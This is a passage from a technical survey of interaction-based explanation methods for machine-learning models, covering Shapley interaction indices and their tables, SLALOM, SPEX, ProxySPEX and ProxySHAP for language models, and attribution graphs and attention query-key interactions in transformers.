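| 10 | 0.02, 0 | 0.05, −0.15 | 0.11, −0.40 |

For a product of ten binary features, each feature therefore has an n-Shapley value of −0.4, although adding a feature never lowers the output.

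Tsai and colleagues give an example in which Shapley-Taylor does badly. Eleven people can work on a task. Anyone working alone produces nothing, and a team of s people produces s units minus 0.1 for every pair in the team, because some pairs don't cooperate. The second difference for any two people joining a team of two or more is therefore −0.1. The table shows the scores and the output they predict for teams of different sizes.

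| | Each person | Each pair | Team of 1 | Team of 2 | Team of 5 | Team of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | | | 0 | 1.9 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| n-Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The three pair scores for the same task are negative, positive and zero, although all three average the same second differences. These differences are 1.9 when nobody else is present, −1.1 when one other person is present, and −0.1 when two or more are present. Shapley-Taylor gives the most weight to small sets of other people, where the large positive value occurs. The Shapley interaction index weights all set sizes equally, and Faith-Shap gives the most weight to medium-sized sets.

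Faith-Shap is the best choice here for someone who wants to predict the output of a typical team. But it gives each person a score of 0.95 units even though a person working alone produces nothing, while Shapley-Taylor correctly gives each person zero. A pair score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which index produced it.

### When the order is high enough

The scores agree if the model has no interactions above the chosen order. Bordt and von Luxburg consider a GAM of order n, whose terms each involve at most n features, and assume that random values from the data replace absent features. They prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n are then identical, and that each group's score is its pure term. These scores, collected for enough inputs, can be used to draw the model's curves and heatmaps. Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1 and recover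 models without interactions.

The theorem holds because averaging a term over random values of one feature leaves a function of the term's other features. Random replacement therefore never creates a term of higher order than those already in the model. The indices differ only in how they distribute terms above order n, so they give the same scores when the model has no such terms.

Fitting values can create larger terms, as they do for SUM when its features correlate, so the theorem covers these values only when the features are independent.

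Bordt and von Luxburg also checked the result by training a GAM without interactions on data about people's travel to work and computing its Shapley values with the default version of Kernel SHAP, which approximates them. The scores lay almost exactly on the model's curve, even where the curve had sudden steps.

Enouen and Liu proved that Faith-Shap can fail when the model has interactions above the chosen order. The failure can be severe, as when the output is 1 if at least two of three binary features are on and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zeros, the pure terms at (1,1,1) are 0 for each feature, 1 for each pair and −2 for all three. At order two, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values give each feature ⅓ and each pair 0. The additive function (x1 + x2 + x3)/3 gets the same scores, so they show no interactions even though no feature in the original function has any effect alone. Shapley-Taylor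 gives each feature 0 and each pair ⅓, which at least shows that the features interact.

Bordt and von Luxburg examined how high the order needs to be in practice by computing all the pure terms of several models with few features. Some boosted trees needed only small groups of features, while a random forest that predicted people's incomes relied on very large ones. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar cases in the training data, had interactions of very high order but tended to be less accurate than GAMs without any interactions.

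Such a classifier would need an enormous list of scores, but it is easy to explain by showing the similar cases it used. High-order interactions make a model hard to explain with scores, but another form of explanation may still be simple.

### The price in length and computation

The number of scores grows quickly with the number of features and the order. The table leaves out the constant.

| Features | Scores at order 2 | Scores at order 3 | Subsets of features |
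|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,350 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

*shapiq* (2024), which describes a software library for these indices, treats the choice of order as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Even at order two, an explanation with 20 features contains 210 scores. Printing only the largest scores shortens the list, but they then no longer add up to the output.

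Bordt and von Luxburg use a more compact display, with one bar per feature. They divide each group's score equally among its features and colour the parts of each bar by group size. The bars show how much of a feature's score comes from pairs, groups of three and so on, but not which other features are involved.

Exact scores for an arbitrary model, like exact Shapley values, require the model's output for every subset in the last column. With more than about 20 features, explainers therefore usually have to sample subsets. Tsai and colleagues counted the model evaluations needed for accurate pair scores. For film reviews of 15 words, Faith-Shap needed 887 evaluations, Shapley-Taylor 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. For bank-marketing data with 17 features, the three methods needed 894, 7,368 and 10,422 evaluations, respectively.

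Tsai and colleagues compared the estimates for each index with that index's own exact values. They fitted Faith-Shap by regression with a penalty on large scores and estimated the other two indices from random orders. The counts therefore reflect both the index and the estimation method, and don't show that one index is inherently easier to estimate.

Another option is to fit a surrogate whose exact scores take little computation. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a compressed sum of products as the surrogate. If every feature's presence is set to the same fraction t, the surrogate's output is a polynomial in t, and the coefficient of t³, for example, is the sum of all the three-way terms. Evaluating similar polynomials at a few values of t is enough to compute the scores. For one pair among 20 features, this takes 76 evaluations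 of the surrogate.

At similar accuracy, the method was 25 to 1,000 times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ, which uses sampling. But the scores are exact only for the surrogate. If the surrogate's output differs from the model's by at most ε for every subset, a Shapley value can be off by up to 2ε and a pair score by up to 4ε, because a second difference combines four outputs. This limit doubles with each additional order of interaction. Methods that scale to hundreds of inputs rely on most interactions being absent.

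Random replacement adds another source of error, because the explainer estimates each average from a limited number of cases. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard patterns, in which all the variation comes from one large interaction. With up to a million samples, they could precisely measure an interaction among three features but only detect one among seven. Too few samples produced false interactions among smaller groups.

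### Second derivatives of neural networks

Interactions in neural networks can also be scored without subsets, using the second derivative of the output with respect to two features. This derivative measures how fast the output's slope along one feature changes as the other feature changes. According to Tsang and colleagues, researchers used such derivatives to find interactions in regression models in 2003 and in small neural networks in 2006.

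A second derivative at the input itself can miss an interaction, because a trained network is often flat around the cases it has learned. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, therefore average over a path from a baseline. Their method, *Integrated Hessians*, applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first application gives x1 a score, which is itself a function of all the features. The second finds how much of that score comes from x2. With a baseline of zeros, the result is:

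Γ(1,2) = x1x2 ∫∫ αβ f₁₂(αβx) dα dβ

Here f₁₂ is the second derivative with respect to x1 and x2, and α and β run from 0 to 1. For the product x1x2 at (1,1), f₁₂ is 1 everywhere, so Γ(1,2) is ¼. Γ(2,1) is also ¼, as is the entry for each feature by itself. The four entries add up to the output of 1, but half of it is assigned to the features separately, even though the product is 0 whenever either feature is 0.

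Many networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues get around this by replacing the unit max(0, z) with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining the network. The scores still depend on how the network behaves between the four corners. If a network computes AND as max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), Γ(1,2) approaches 0.17 as the smooth curve approaches max(0, z), compared with 0.25 if it uses the product x1·x2.

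In tests with 5, 50 and 500 features, Integrated Hessians were slower than other methods for few features, but their running time scaled much better. For 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, even a rough approximation of the Shapley interaction index would take an estimated 1,000 hours.

### The same score for opposite logic

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of a pair score's sign, in which a positive score means the features complement each other and a negative score means they are redundant. This interpretation works for AND and OR at (1,1), but not in general. The table shows the pure terms when absent features take random values and all four inputs are equally common.

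| Case | x1 | x2 | Pair | Why changing x1 alone has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR at (1,1) | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ | x2 already makes the output 1 |
| AND at (1,0) | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | x2 keeps the output at 0 |
| AND at (0,0) | −¼ | −¼ | ¼ | x2 already makes the output 0 |

In the first case, the features substitute for each other. In the second, x2 cancels the effect of x1. Both cases have a pair score of −¼ and a score of ¼ for x1, so only the score of x2 distinguishes them. The third case has a positive pair score, yet the features are redundant, because the output is 0 if either one is off.

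A complete list for two features contains the answer, since a reader can add up the terms to get all four average outputs. But this takes some arithmetic, and the reader has to know which feature is x1's partner, which could be any of 19 if there are 20 features.

### Labels for how a feature acts

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, proposes adding a word to each feature's score. The method compares the case to be explained with rows drawn at random from the data. For each feature and each row, it evaluates the model on four inputs:

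1. the case itself
2. the case with this feature's value taken from the row
3. the row with this feature's value taken from the case
4. the row itself

The first output minus the second is the feature's effect in context. The third minus the fourth is its standalone effect. The second minus the fourth is the effect of all the other features together. The method averages each effect over the rows and then applies a series of rules to classify the feature. A feature is *inactive* if neither its effect in context nor its standalone effect is large enough to matter, and *standalone* if the two are about equal. It is *reversed* if they have opposite signs and *amplified* if the effect is larger in context.

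That leaves features whose effect is weaker in context. Such a feature is *redundant* if the other features push the output in the same direction strongly enough to replace at least half of the lost effect. Otherwise it is *gated*, meaning that the other features switch it off or weaken it without replacing it. For x1 in the small functions, the rules give:

| Case | Standalone effect | Effect in context | Effect of the other feature | Label |
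|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM at (1,1) | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | standalone |
| AND at (1,1) | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | amplified |
| OR at (1,1) | ¼ | 0 | ¼ | redundant |
| AND at (1,0) | ¼ | 0 | −¼ | gated |
| XOR at (1,1) | 0 | −½ | 0 | amplified |

The labels separate the two cases with a pair score of −¼ but don't separate AND from XOR at (1,1), because XOR's features have no standalone effect to reverse. Oh's example of a reversed feature is x1 in 2x1 − 3x1x2, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising x1 increases the output on average but lowers it when x2 is above 0.8.

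Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on artificial data for which the right label was known. The table shows how often several sets of rules gave the right label.

| Rules applied to | All cases | Redundant | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh's four evaluations | 86–88% | 74% | 76% |
| n-Shapley values: x1's own score and pair score | 49–50% | 0% | 0% |
| n-Shapley values: the same, plus the scores of all other features | 88–91% | 89% | 73% |
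| n-Shapley values: x1's scores, plus the known partner's own score | 91–94% | 99% | 75% |

The zeros in the second row are expected because x1's own score and pair score are the same in both situations. When the rules also use the other features' scores, n-Shapley values do at least as well as Oh's evaluations. The longer list therefore already contained the information, and the main contribution is the set of rules for reading it. Oh reaches the same conclusion.

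The four evaluations do have a practical advantage, because the computation they require grows only in proportion to the number of features. Explaining 20 features with 100 rows takes about 6,100 model evaluations. However, n-Shapley values were slightly better at finding which pairs interact. When Oh ranked all pairs by their scores, 94% to 95% of the top-ranked pairs were true interactions, compared with 86% to 91% for the new method.

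On real data, Oh looked for features that had nearly the same Shapley value but acted differently. Oh used random forests for medical charges, wine quality, Californian house prices and bicycle rentals. After removing inactive features and uncertain labels, Oh compared 812 scores, each for one feature in one case. Among pairs of scores with the same sign and a difference of at most 10%, the labels differed in 45% for medical charges, 51% for both wine and bicycles, and 57% for houses.

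These shares are close to what chance would produce. The most common label covered 47% of the scores, so two scores picked at random would have different labels at least 55% of the time. Nearly equal Shapley values are therefore weak evidence that two features act in the same way. A classifier that predicted the label from the Shapley value alone was right only 37% of the time, less often than if it had always chosen the most common label.

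The labels also depend on the threshold for how large an effect must be to count. In another test on artificial data, Oh compared the labels for trained models with those for the true functions. The two sets agreed in 60% to 70% of cases when the threshold was 1% of the output's standard deviation, and in 97% when it was 20%. Oh did not test whether the labels help people understand a model.

Among the smokers in the medical data, smoking had a standalone effect of about $18,800 on the predicted charge. The other features added an average of $7,200 to this effect for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted an average of $8,800 for those below 30. The label for an obese smoker was "amplified", but it did not identify the feature responsible. Oh had to compute scores for pairs to find that it was body-mass index.

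## Explaining language models: word scores, interaction scores and internal graphs

A list of word scores cannot show that two words are positive only as a pair. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which is praise although it contains two negative words. Hiding "never" changes the predicted sentiment from positive to negative, so methods that score one word at a time give "never" a positive score, and they do the same for "fails".

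Suppose a model scores the sentence 1 when both words are present, −1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. The pure terms are −1 for each word and 3 for the pair. Each word's Shapley value is ½, the same as in a model that adds ½ for each word.

Pair scores would reveal the double negative in a six-word sentence. But a thousand-word film review has 499,500 pairs of words, and the groups that matter may be larger than pairs.

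### Attention takes averages

Most language models are *transformers*. They split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and combine information from different tokens through *attention*. A transformer with a single layer classifies a text in four steps:

1. It turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's *value vector*.
2. It gives each token an attention weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
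3. It averages the value vectors using these weights.
4. A final network computes the output from this average and from one token of the text, usually the first or the last.

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) that such a network cannot be additive in its tokens. If a text repeats the word "perfect" k times and contains nothing else, all k value vectors are identical, so their average does not depend on k. The token that the final network uses is also the same, so fifty copies produce the same output as one. In an additive model, each further copy would change the output by the word's weight at that position. An additive model can therefore match the network only if every word has zero weight after the first position.

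Transformers usually compute several such averages side by side, in units called *heads*, but k affects none of them. Adding layers doesn't change this. After the first layer, every position again holds the same vector, which doesn't depend on k, so the same argument applies to the next layer. If an empty text scores 0 and one "perfect" scores 1, two copies also score 1, so they behave like OR.

The proof assumes that the network has no information about positions and that a text can consist entirely of copies of one word. Real transformers usually violate the first assumption, and some violate both. BERT, a widely used text classifier, puts a special token at the start of every text. If attention is equal across this token and k others, its weight is 1/(k + 1), so the final network could compute k and turn the average back into a sum. Leemann and colleagues argue that position information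 would not help in practice, because the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length. But with equal attention, the network only has to multiply by the length, which is far easier than memorizing texts.

The theorem also depends on how the explainer removes words. If it masks them with a marker instead of deleting them, every version of the text has the same length, so the average is the sum divided by a constant, and a transformer with equal attention weights can be additive. The theorem is therefore a problem for methods that delete words, such as LIME, but not for methods that mask them.

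Experiments on ordinary transformers, which use position information, are stronger evidence. Leemann and colleagues generated texts of about 15 words from a vocabulary of ten, gave each word a weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and set the log-odds of each text's label to the sum of its words' weights. They trained BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and GPT-2 on these texts. When the input was "perfect" repeated different numbers of times, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, however many layers they had. Simple fully connected networks learned, with some error, the linear increase in log-odds with each added copy.

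Each copy of "perfect" should have had a Shapley value of 1.5. For BERT and GPT-2, the values were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. Texts that consist of one repeated word almost never occur in the training data, so the test shows how the networks extrapolate, not how accurate they are on typical texts.

### A value and an importance for each token

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that takes averages too. Their *SLALOM* (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model) gives each token i a *value* vᵢ and an *importance* sᵢ, and predicts the log-odds as:

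F = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

A token's value is the output for that token alone. Its importance determines how much it counts when it appears with other tokens. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

If a model follows this formula exactly, both numbers can be calculated from its scores on a few short texts. Suppose "great" alone scores 3, "the" alone scores 1, and the two together score 2.8. The weight of "great" is then (2.8 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.9, and the weight of "the" is 0.1. The ratio is 9, so the importance of "great" is higher by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Calculating the numbers for a vocabulary of V tokens takes 2V − 1 runs of the model. Small errors can distort this calculation badly, so the software fits the numbers to many altered texts instead.

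The values are easy to misread because a word with a positive value can still lower the score. Adding a word moves the average towards that word's value, so a word with a value of 1 lowers the score of a review that otherwise scores 2. Slightly increasing a token's weight changes the score in proportion to αᵢ(vᵢ − F). To rank tokens, Leemann and colleagues use vᵢ exp(sᵢ), which leaves out F and can therefore have the wrong sign.

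SLALOM includes only the interactions that averaging produces, so it can't represent a double negative such as "never fails". If "never" and "fails" each lower the score when added alone, both have values below the average of the remaining words. Adding both must therefore also lower the score, whatever their importances. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

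SLALOM still predicts the effect of deleting words well. When up to ten tokens were missing from a review, its mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method, which adds up one score per token. Sampling may explain part of the gain, since it was fitted to texts with a limited number of deletions, much like those in the test, while standard LIME deletes a random number of words.

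With 5,000 altered texts per explanation, SLALOM took 3.8 seconds, LIME 3.9 and SHAP 11.6. SLALOM and SHAP did equally well on average in a test that depends only on the ranking of words, so SLALOM's advantage is in predicting amounts.

### A few large coefficients

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, can represent the double negative. It hides words by replacing them with a marker for an unknown word, and treats the model's output as a function of which words are visible. It writes this function as a *Fourier transform*, a sum with one coefficient for every group of words. Each coefficient is subtracted if an odd number of the group's words are visible, and added otherwise.

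| Function | Constant | x1 | x2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| AND | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| OR | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| XOR | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| "never fails" | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

With these signs, the Fourier coefficients are the pure terms under random replacement when each feature is on half of the time. Pure terms with a fixed baseline also describe the function completely, but computing a five-word term requires adding and subtracting 32 outputs, so small errors can build up. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all masks, which keeps such errors small.

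A text of 300 words has 2³⁰⁰ coefficients. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and finds them in three steps:

1. It runs the model on 256 masks, chosen so that their outputs yield 256 sums, each over a different batch of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many batches contain exactly one.
2. It repeats the runs with certain words flipped in every mask, so that hidden words become visible and visible ones hidden. A flip reverses the sign of a coefficient if the group contains an odd number of flipped words. The pattern of reversals identifies the group.
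3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from every batch that contains them and searches again, because a batch that held two large coefficients may now hold one.

For example, if flipping "never" or "fails" reverses the sign but flipping any other word does not, the group is "never" and "fails". Flipping words one at a time would take one repetition per word. SPEX instead selects the words to flip using an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover messages sent over noisy channels. Fifty selections are enough for a text of 900 words, even if a few signs are wrong, as long as the groups are small.

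SPEX runs the whole procedure on three sets of masks. At the main setting, this takes 21,504 model calls for 12 to 36 features and 39,168 for 467 to 973 features. Listing every group of up to five words in a 900-word text would produce trillions of candidates. SPEX saves no model calls on short texts. A 14-word text has only 16,384 possible masks, so running the model on all of them takes fewer calls.

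Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews classified by DistilBERT and on two question sets, HotpotQA and DROP, answered by a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and the features there were whole sentences. DROP questions require operations such as counting and adding, and the features there were words. For the questions, the explained output measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. The table shows the R² on 10,000 new random masks per text. The pair model is Faith-Banzhaf, a relative of Faith-Shap that gives all masks equal weight.

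| Data | Features | LIME | Pair model | SPEX | Coefficients found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Reviews | 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews | 128–255 words | 0.63 | – | 0.82 | 114 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 79 |
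| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 | 73 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | – | 0.55 | 36 |

SPEX was more faithful than LIME at every length. Where the pair model was feasible, it achieved much of SPEX's improvement over LIME, including almost nine-tenths of it on reviews of 32 to 63 words. On HotpotQA texts of 32 to 63 sentences, the pair model was slightly better than SPEX. SPEX's advantage is that it still works when there are too many pairs to list.

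The last column is weaker evidence of sparsity than it seems. SPEX found fewer coefficients in longer reviews, but its R² also fell, so it may have missed many small ones. The results still show that about a hundred coefficients can reproduce 82% of the variation for a review of roughly 200 words.

For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction that SPEX found was between the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. The groups are harder to interpret when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever achieves nothing. GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" that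 pushed the model towards this wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original problem, but the result doesn't establish this.

For a small Llama model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in a sentence warning that pulling the lever could cause strain. This was puzzling because the warning is a reason not to pull the lever, so it should have helped. When the sentence was removed as a check, the model's accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%.

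### Nested interactions and boosted trees

Tens of thousands of calls per explanation take a lot of compute with a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of calls by using a second regularity. Large interactions tend to be nested, meaning that if a group of three words has a large coefficient, so do many of the pairs and single words within it.

To measure this, they ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until its R² exceeded 0.9, and ranked the coefficients by size. For each group near the top, they removed one feature at a time and counted how often the smaller group was also near the top. On average, it was more than 80% of the time, however many top coefficients they included. In nearly all cases, they could also build the group one feature at a time with each smaller group along the way near the top.

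Part of this agreement may be automatic, because nearly every pair will appear nested if the list is long enough to include most single words. A stricter count, which required every subset of a group to be in the list, gave lower figures as the list grew, but Butler and colleagues consider these figures strong support too.

Boosted trees suit nested interactions because a greedy tree splits first on a feature that matters by itself and then on features that modify its effect. ProxySPEX works in four steps:

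1. It runs the language model on random masks, each of which hides about half of the features.
2. It trains boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks.
3. It computes the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest, of which about 200 were enough in the experiments.
4. If this improves the predictions on held-out masks, it adjusts the kept coefficients by regression.

The third step makes no more calls to the language model. At each split, it averages the coefficients of the two branches and assigns half of their difference to the groups that also include the split feature. In the tree for AND, the branch with x1 off has a constant of 0. The branch with x1 on has a constant of ½ and a coefficient of −½ for x2. Combining the branches gives a constant of ¼ and coefficients of −¼ for each feature and ¼ for the pair, as in the table above.

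Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with the LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. They used these data:

| Data | Model | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | 20 |
| HotpotQA | Llama | 64–128 sentences | 50 |
| DROP | Llama | 256–512 words | 50 |
| Captioned photographs | CLIP | 60–85 words and image patches | 50 |

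The paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, while its appendix lists one with 3 billion. CLIP measures how well a caption matches an image.

The number of calls was n log₂ n multiplied by 2, 4, 6 or 8, where n is the number of features. For a 256-word review, that is 4,096 to 16,384 calls. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO on average, and the gap widened with more calls because the LASSO stopped improving. SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only with the larger numbers of calls. On reviews and photographs, ProxySPEX matched the fidelity of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls, which made it three times as fast with DistilBERT and five times as fast with CLIP.

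Trees are a poor choice when interactions are not nested. Greedy trees can miss XOR, for example. Boosted trees did badly in a simulation with ten random groups of five features and no smaller terms. The double negative is easier for trees to find because "never" and "fails" each have their own coefficients.

### From trees to Shapley interactions

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also train boosted trees on the model's outputs on masked inputs, but compute a chosen interaction index directly from the trees. Their method, *ProxySHAP*, adds up contributions from the leaves. A leaf contributes to a pair's score only if its path tests both features.

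For the Shapley interaction index of two features, a leaf with output c contributes c if its path requires both features to be present or both to be absent, and −c if it requires one to be present and the other absent. XOR has two leaves with output 1, both of the second kind, so the pair's score is −2. If the path also tests other features, the contribution is closer to zero. The computation grows in proportion to the size of the tree, whereas the number of Fourier coefficients can grow as 4ᵈ for a tree of depth d.

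Scores that are exact for the trees can still be wrong for the language model. Because these indices are linear, a score for the model is the score for the trees plus a score for the trees' errors. ProxySHAP can estimate the error score from the masks it has already used and add it as a correction. However, with n features, the variance of such estimates can grow as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks, where k is the order of the interaction. With 1,000 features, three-way interactions would require far more than a million masks. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 features.

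Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. Only one data set consists of text. It contains film reviews with 14 features, few enough to compute the exact scores from all 16,384 masks. The data sets with the most features, up to 1,776, are tables, and the models explained there are collections of boosted trees. The researchers acknowledge that this favours a tree-based method like ProxySHAP, though it also did best on other kinds of models.

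They also explained how CLIP matches 200 photographs to their captions, with about 60 to 72 features each. ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX in about a tenth of the time. Adding the correction took longer and didn't improve the explanations. ProxySHAP hasn't been tested on long texts.

### What masking leaves uncertain

SPEX and ProxySPEX measure fidelity on random masks that hide each feature with probability ½. For a text of 1,000 words, nearly all such masks hide between 450 and 550 words. A high R² therefore means the explanation predicts the model's output when about half the words are missing. It may not predict the effect of removing one or two words from the original, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

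Both papers also include a test that starts from the complete text, removes a few features chosen using the explanation, and measures how much the output changes. In long texts, removing the features chosen using SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen using the one-word methods. Features chosen using ProxySPEX also had a larger effect than those chosen using the LASSO. SLALOM's test removes up to ten tokens, so its inputs also stay close to the original text. Neither kind of test shows how the output would change if one word replaced another, such as "always" instead of "never".

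Replacing hidden words with a marker is one way of removing them, and a different marker could produce different interactions. If the features are whole sentences, as in HotpotQA, the explanation cannot show interactions between words in the same sentence, such as a double negative.

For questions with free-text answers, the interactions also depend on the scale used for the output, such as probability or log probability. A group of words may lower the likelihood of the original answer either by making the model give a different answer or by making it phrase the same answer differently.

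The models in these tests are small by the standards of late 2026. Larger models can process much longer texts, and their interactions may be more numerous or less nested.

### Graphs with fixed attention

Masking shows which words matter together but not how the network combines them. In 2025, Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs*, which trace a model's answer to one prompt through the network. Researchers first train an auxiliary network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Only a few of the auxiliary network's many units are active at a time, and people can often describe what activates each one. Interpretability researchers also call these units features, but here we call them *internal features* to distinguish them from inputs.

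The graph has a node for each input token, active internal feature and possible output. An arrow shows how much one node directly contributes to another. To make the contributions add up, the method holds all attention weights at their values for that prompt. Attention then becomes a fixed weighted average, so each internal feature has a linear effect through it.

*Transcoders*, which imitate feed-forward layers in this way, had already made such graphs possible. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined them with the part of attention that carries information between positions to produce a graph that was strictly linear for a given input. Finding the important paths took one forward and one backward pass through the network. The paper interpreted the choice of attention weights in a separate step.

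Fixing the attention weights can hide an interaction between features. Suppose a head passes on information x2 only when another internal feature, x1, directs its attention to x2, so that its output is x1x2, or AND. When both features are 1, the attention weight is 1. With this weight fixed, the output is x2, and the graph has an arrow of strength 1 from x2 and none from x1. Yet switching off either feature would reduce the output to zero. A head that always attended to x2 would have the same graph.

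The thresholds of internal features can also hide interactions. The unit max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) also computes AND, but its graph at (1,1) shows a contribution of 1 from each input. A reader who knows the threshold can work out that the unit needs both inputs. The arrows alone are a local linear fit, with the limits described earlier.

### Attention scores as pairs of internal features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added an explanation of the attention weights to the graphs, based on how a head computes them. The position that receives information produces a *query*, and each position that could supply information produces a *key*. The head multiplies the query's numbers by each key's and adds up the products to get a score for that position, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

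Both query and key are linear functions of the vectors at their positions. If each vector is a sum of internal features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ aᵢbⱼwᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the strength of internal feature i at the receiving position, bⱼ is the strength of internal feature j at the supplying position, and wᵢⱼ is a number determined by the head and the two features. For instance, a head might give a high score when one position has an internal feature for an unfinished name and the other has one for a matching surname, because the pair makes a contribution that neither feature could make alone.

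Order two is enough for this score because the formula contains no products of three internal features. Constants in the queries and keys add some one-feature terms, and any part of the vectors that the internal features do not reproduce adds terms with no clear interpretation. The list can still be long, since with 50 active internal features at each position, a single head has 2,500 pairs for every two positions.

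The pairs explain the score exactly but not the final attention weight. Raising one position's score by 2 multiplies its weight relative to any other position by about 7.4. How much the weight itself rises depends on the scores of all the other positions, so the weight has higher-order interactions. The head's output also depends on what it copies, which can be a third internal feature. An ordinary arrow joins only two nodes, so a graph needs extra information on its arrows to show why the head attended where it did.

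*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding interpretable parts of queries and keys without first listing internal features. The method uses differences in how queries and keys vary together to split their shared space into low-dimensional components. Attention scores are high when a query and a key align within one of these components. After testing the method in a simplified setting, Lee and colleagues applied it to large language models and found components for semantic categories and for *binding*, which keeps track of which items in a text belong together. One such component can summarize many pairs, which makes the explanation shorter than a list of all pairs.

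### Interacting attention heads

The methods for masking words can also mask parts of the network. Butler and colleagues treated attention heads as features and used ProxySPEX to find which ones interact. They ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 231 multiple-choice questions about American history, using 120 for fitting and the rest for testing. They studied three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random selections of heads and measured the model's accuracy each time. Collecting the data took about two and a half hours per group on one graphics processor.

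They then used the fitted functions to choose which heads to keep. At all three reported pruning levels, the models pruned with ProxySPEX answered more test questions correctly than those pruned with the LASSO or the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for a larger share of the variation in the last group of layers than in the earlier ones.

The experiment creates some of these interactions. After switching off heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining output in each layer to compensate. If half of a layer's heads were off, the others counted double. A head's effect therefore depended on how many heads in its layer remained, even if the heads did not otherwise affect one another. The scaling applied to all three groups, so it doesn't by itself explain why the share rose in later layers, but it makes the size of the share hard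 to interpret. Scoring each answer as right or wrong can also create interactions, because it imposes a cut-off. With 111 test questions, a difference of a few percentage points between two pruned models could be due to chance.

Single heads may not be the best units either. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues discuss *attention superposition*, the possibility that a model spreads one attention-related function over several heads while each head takes part in several functions. They present their results as preliminary. If models do this, some interactions between heads will reflect how the network stores a single function, and an explanation based on internal features could be simpler than one based on heads.
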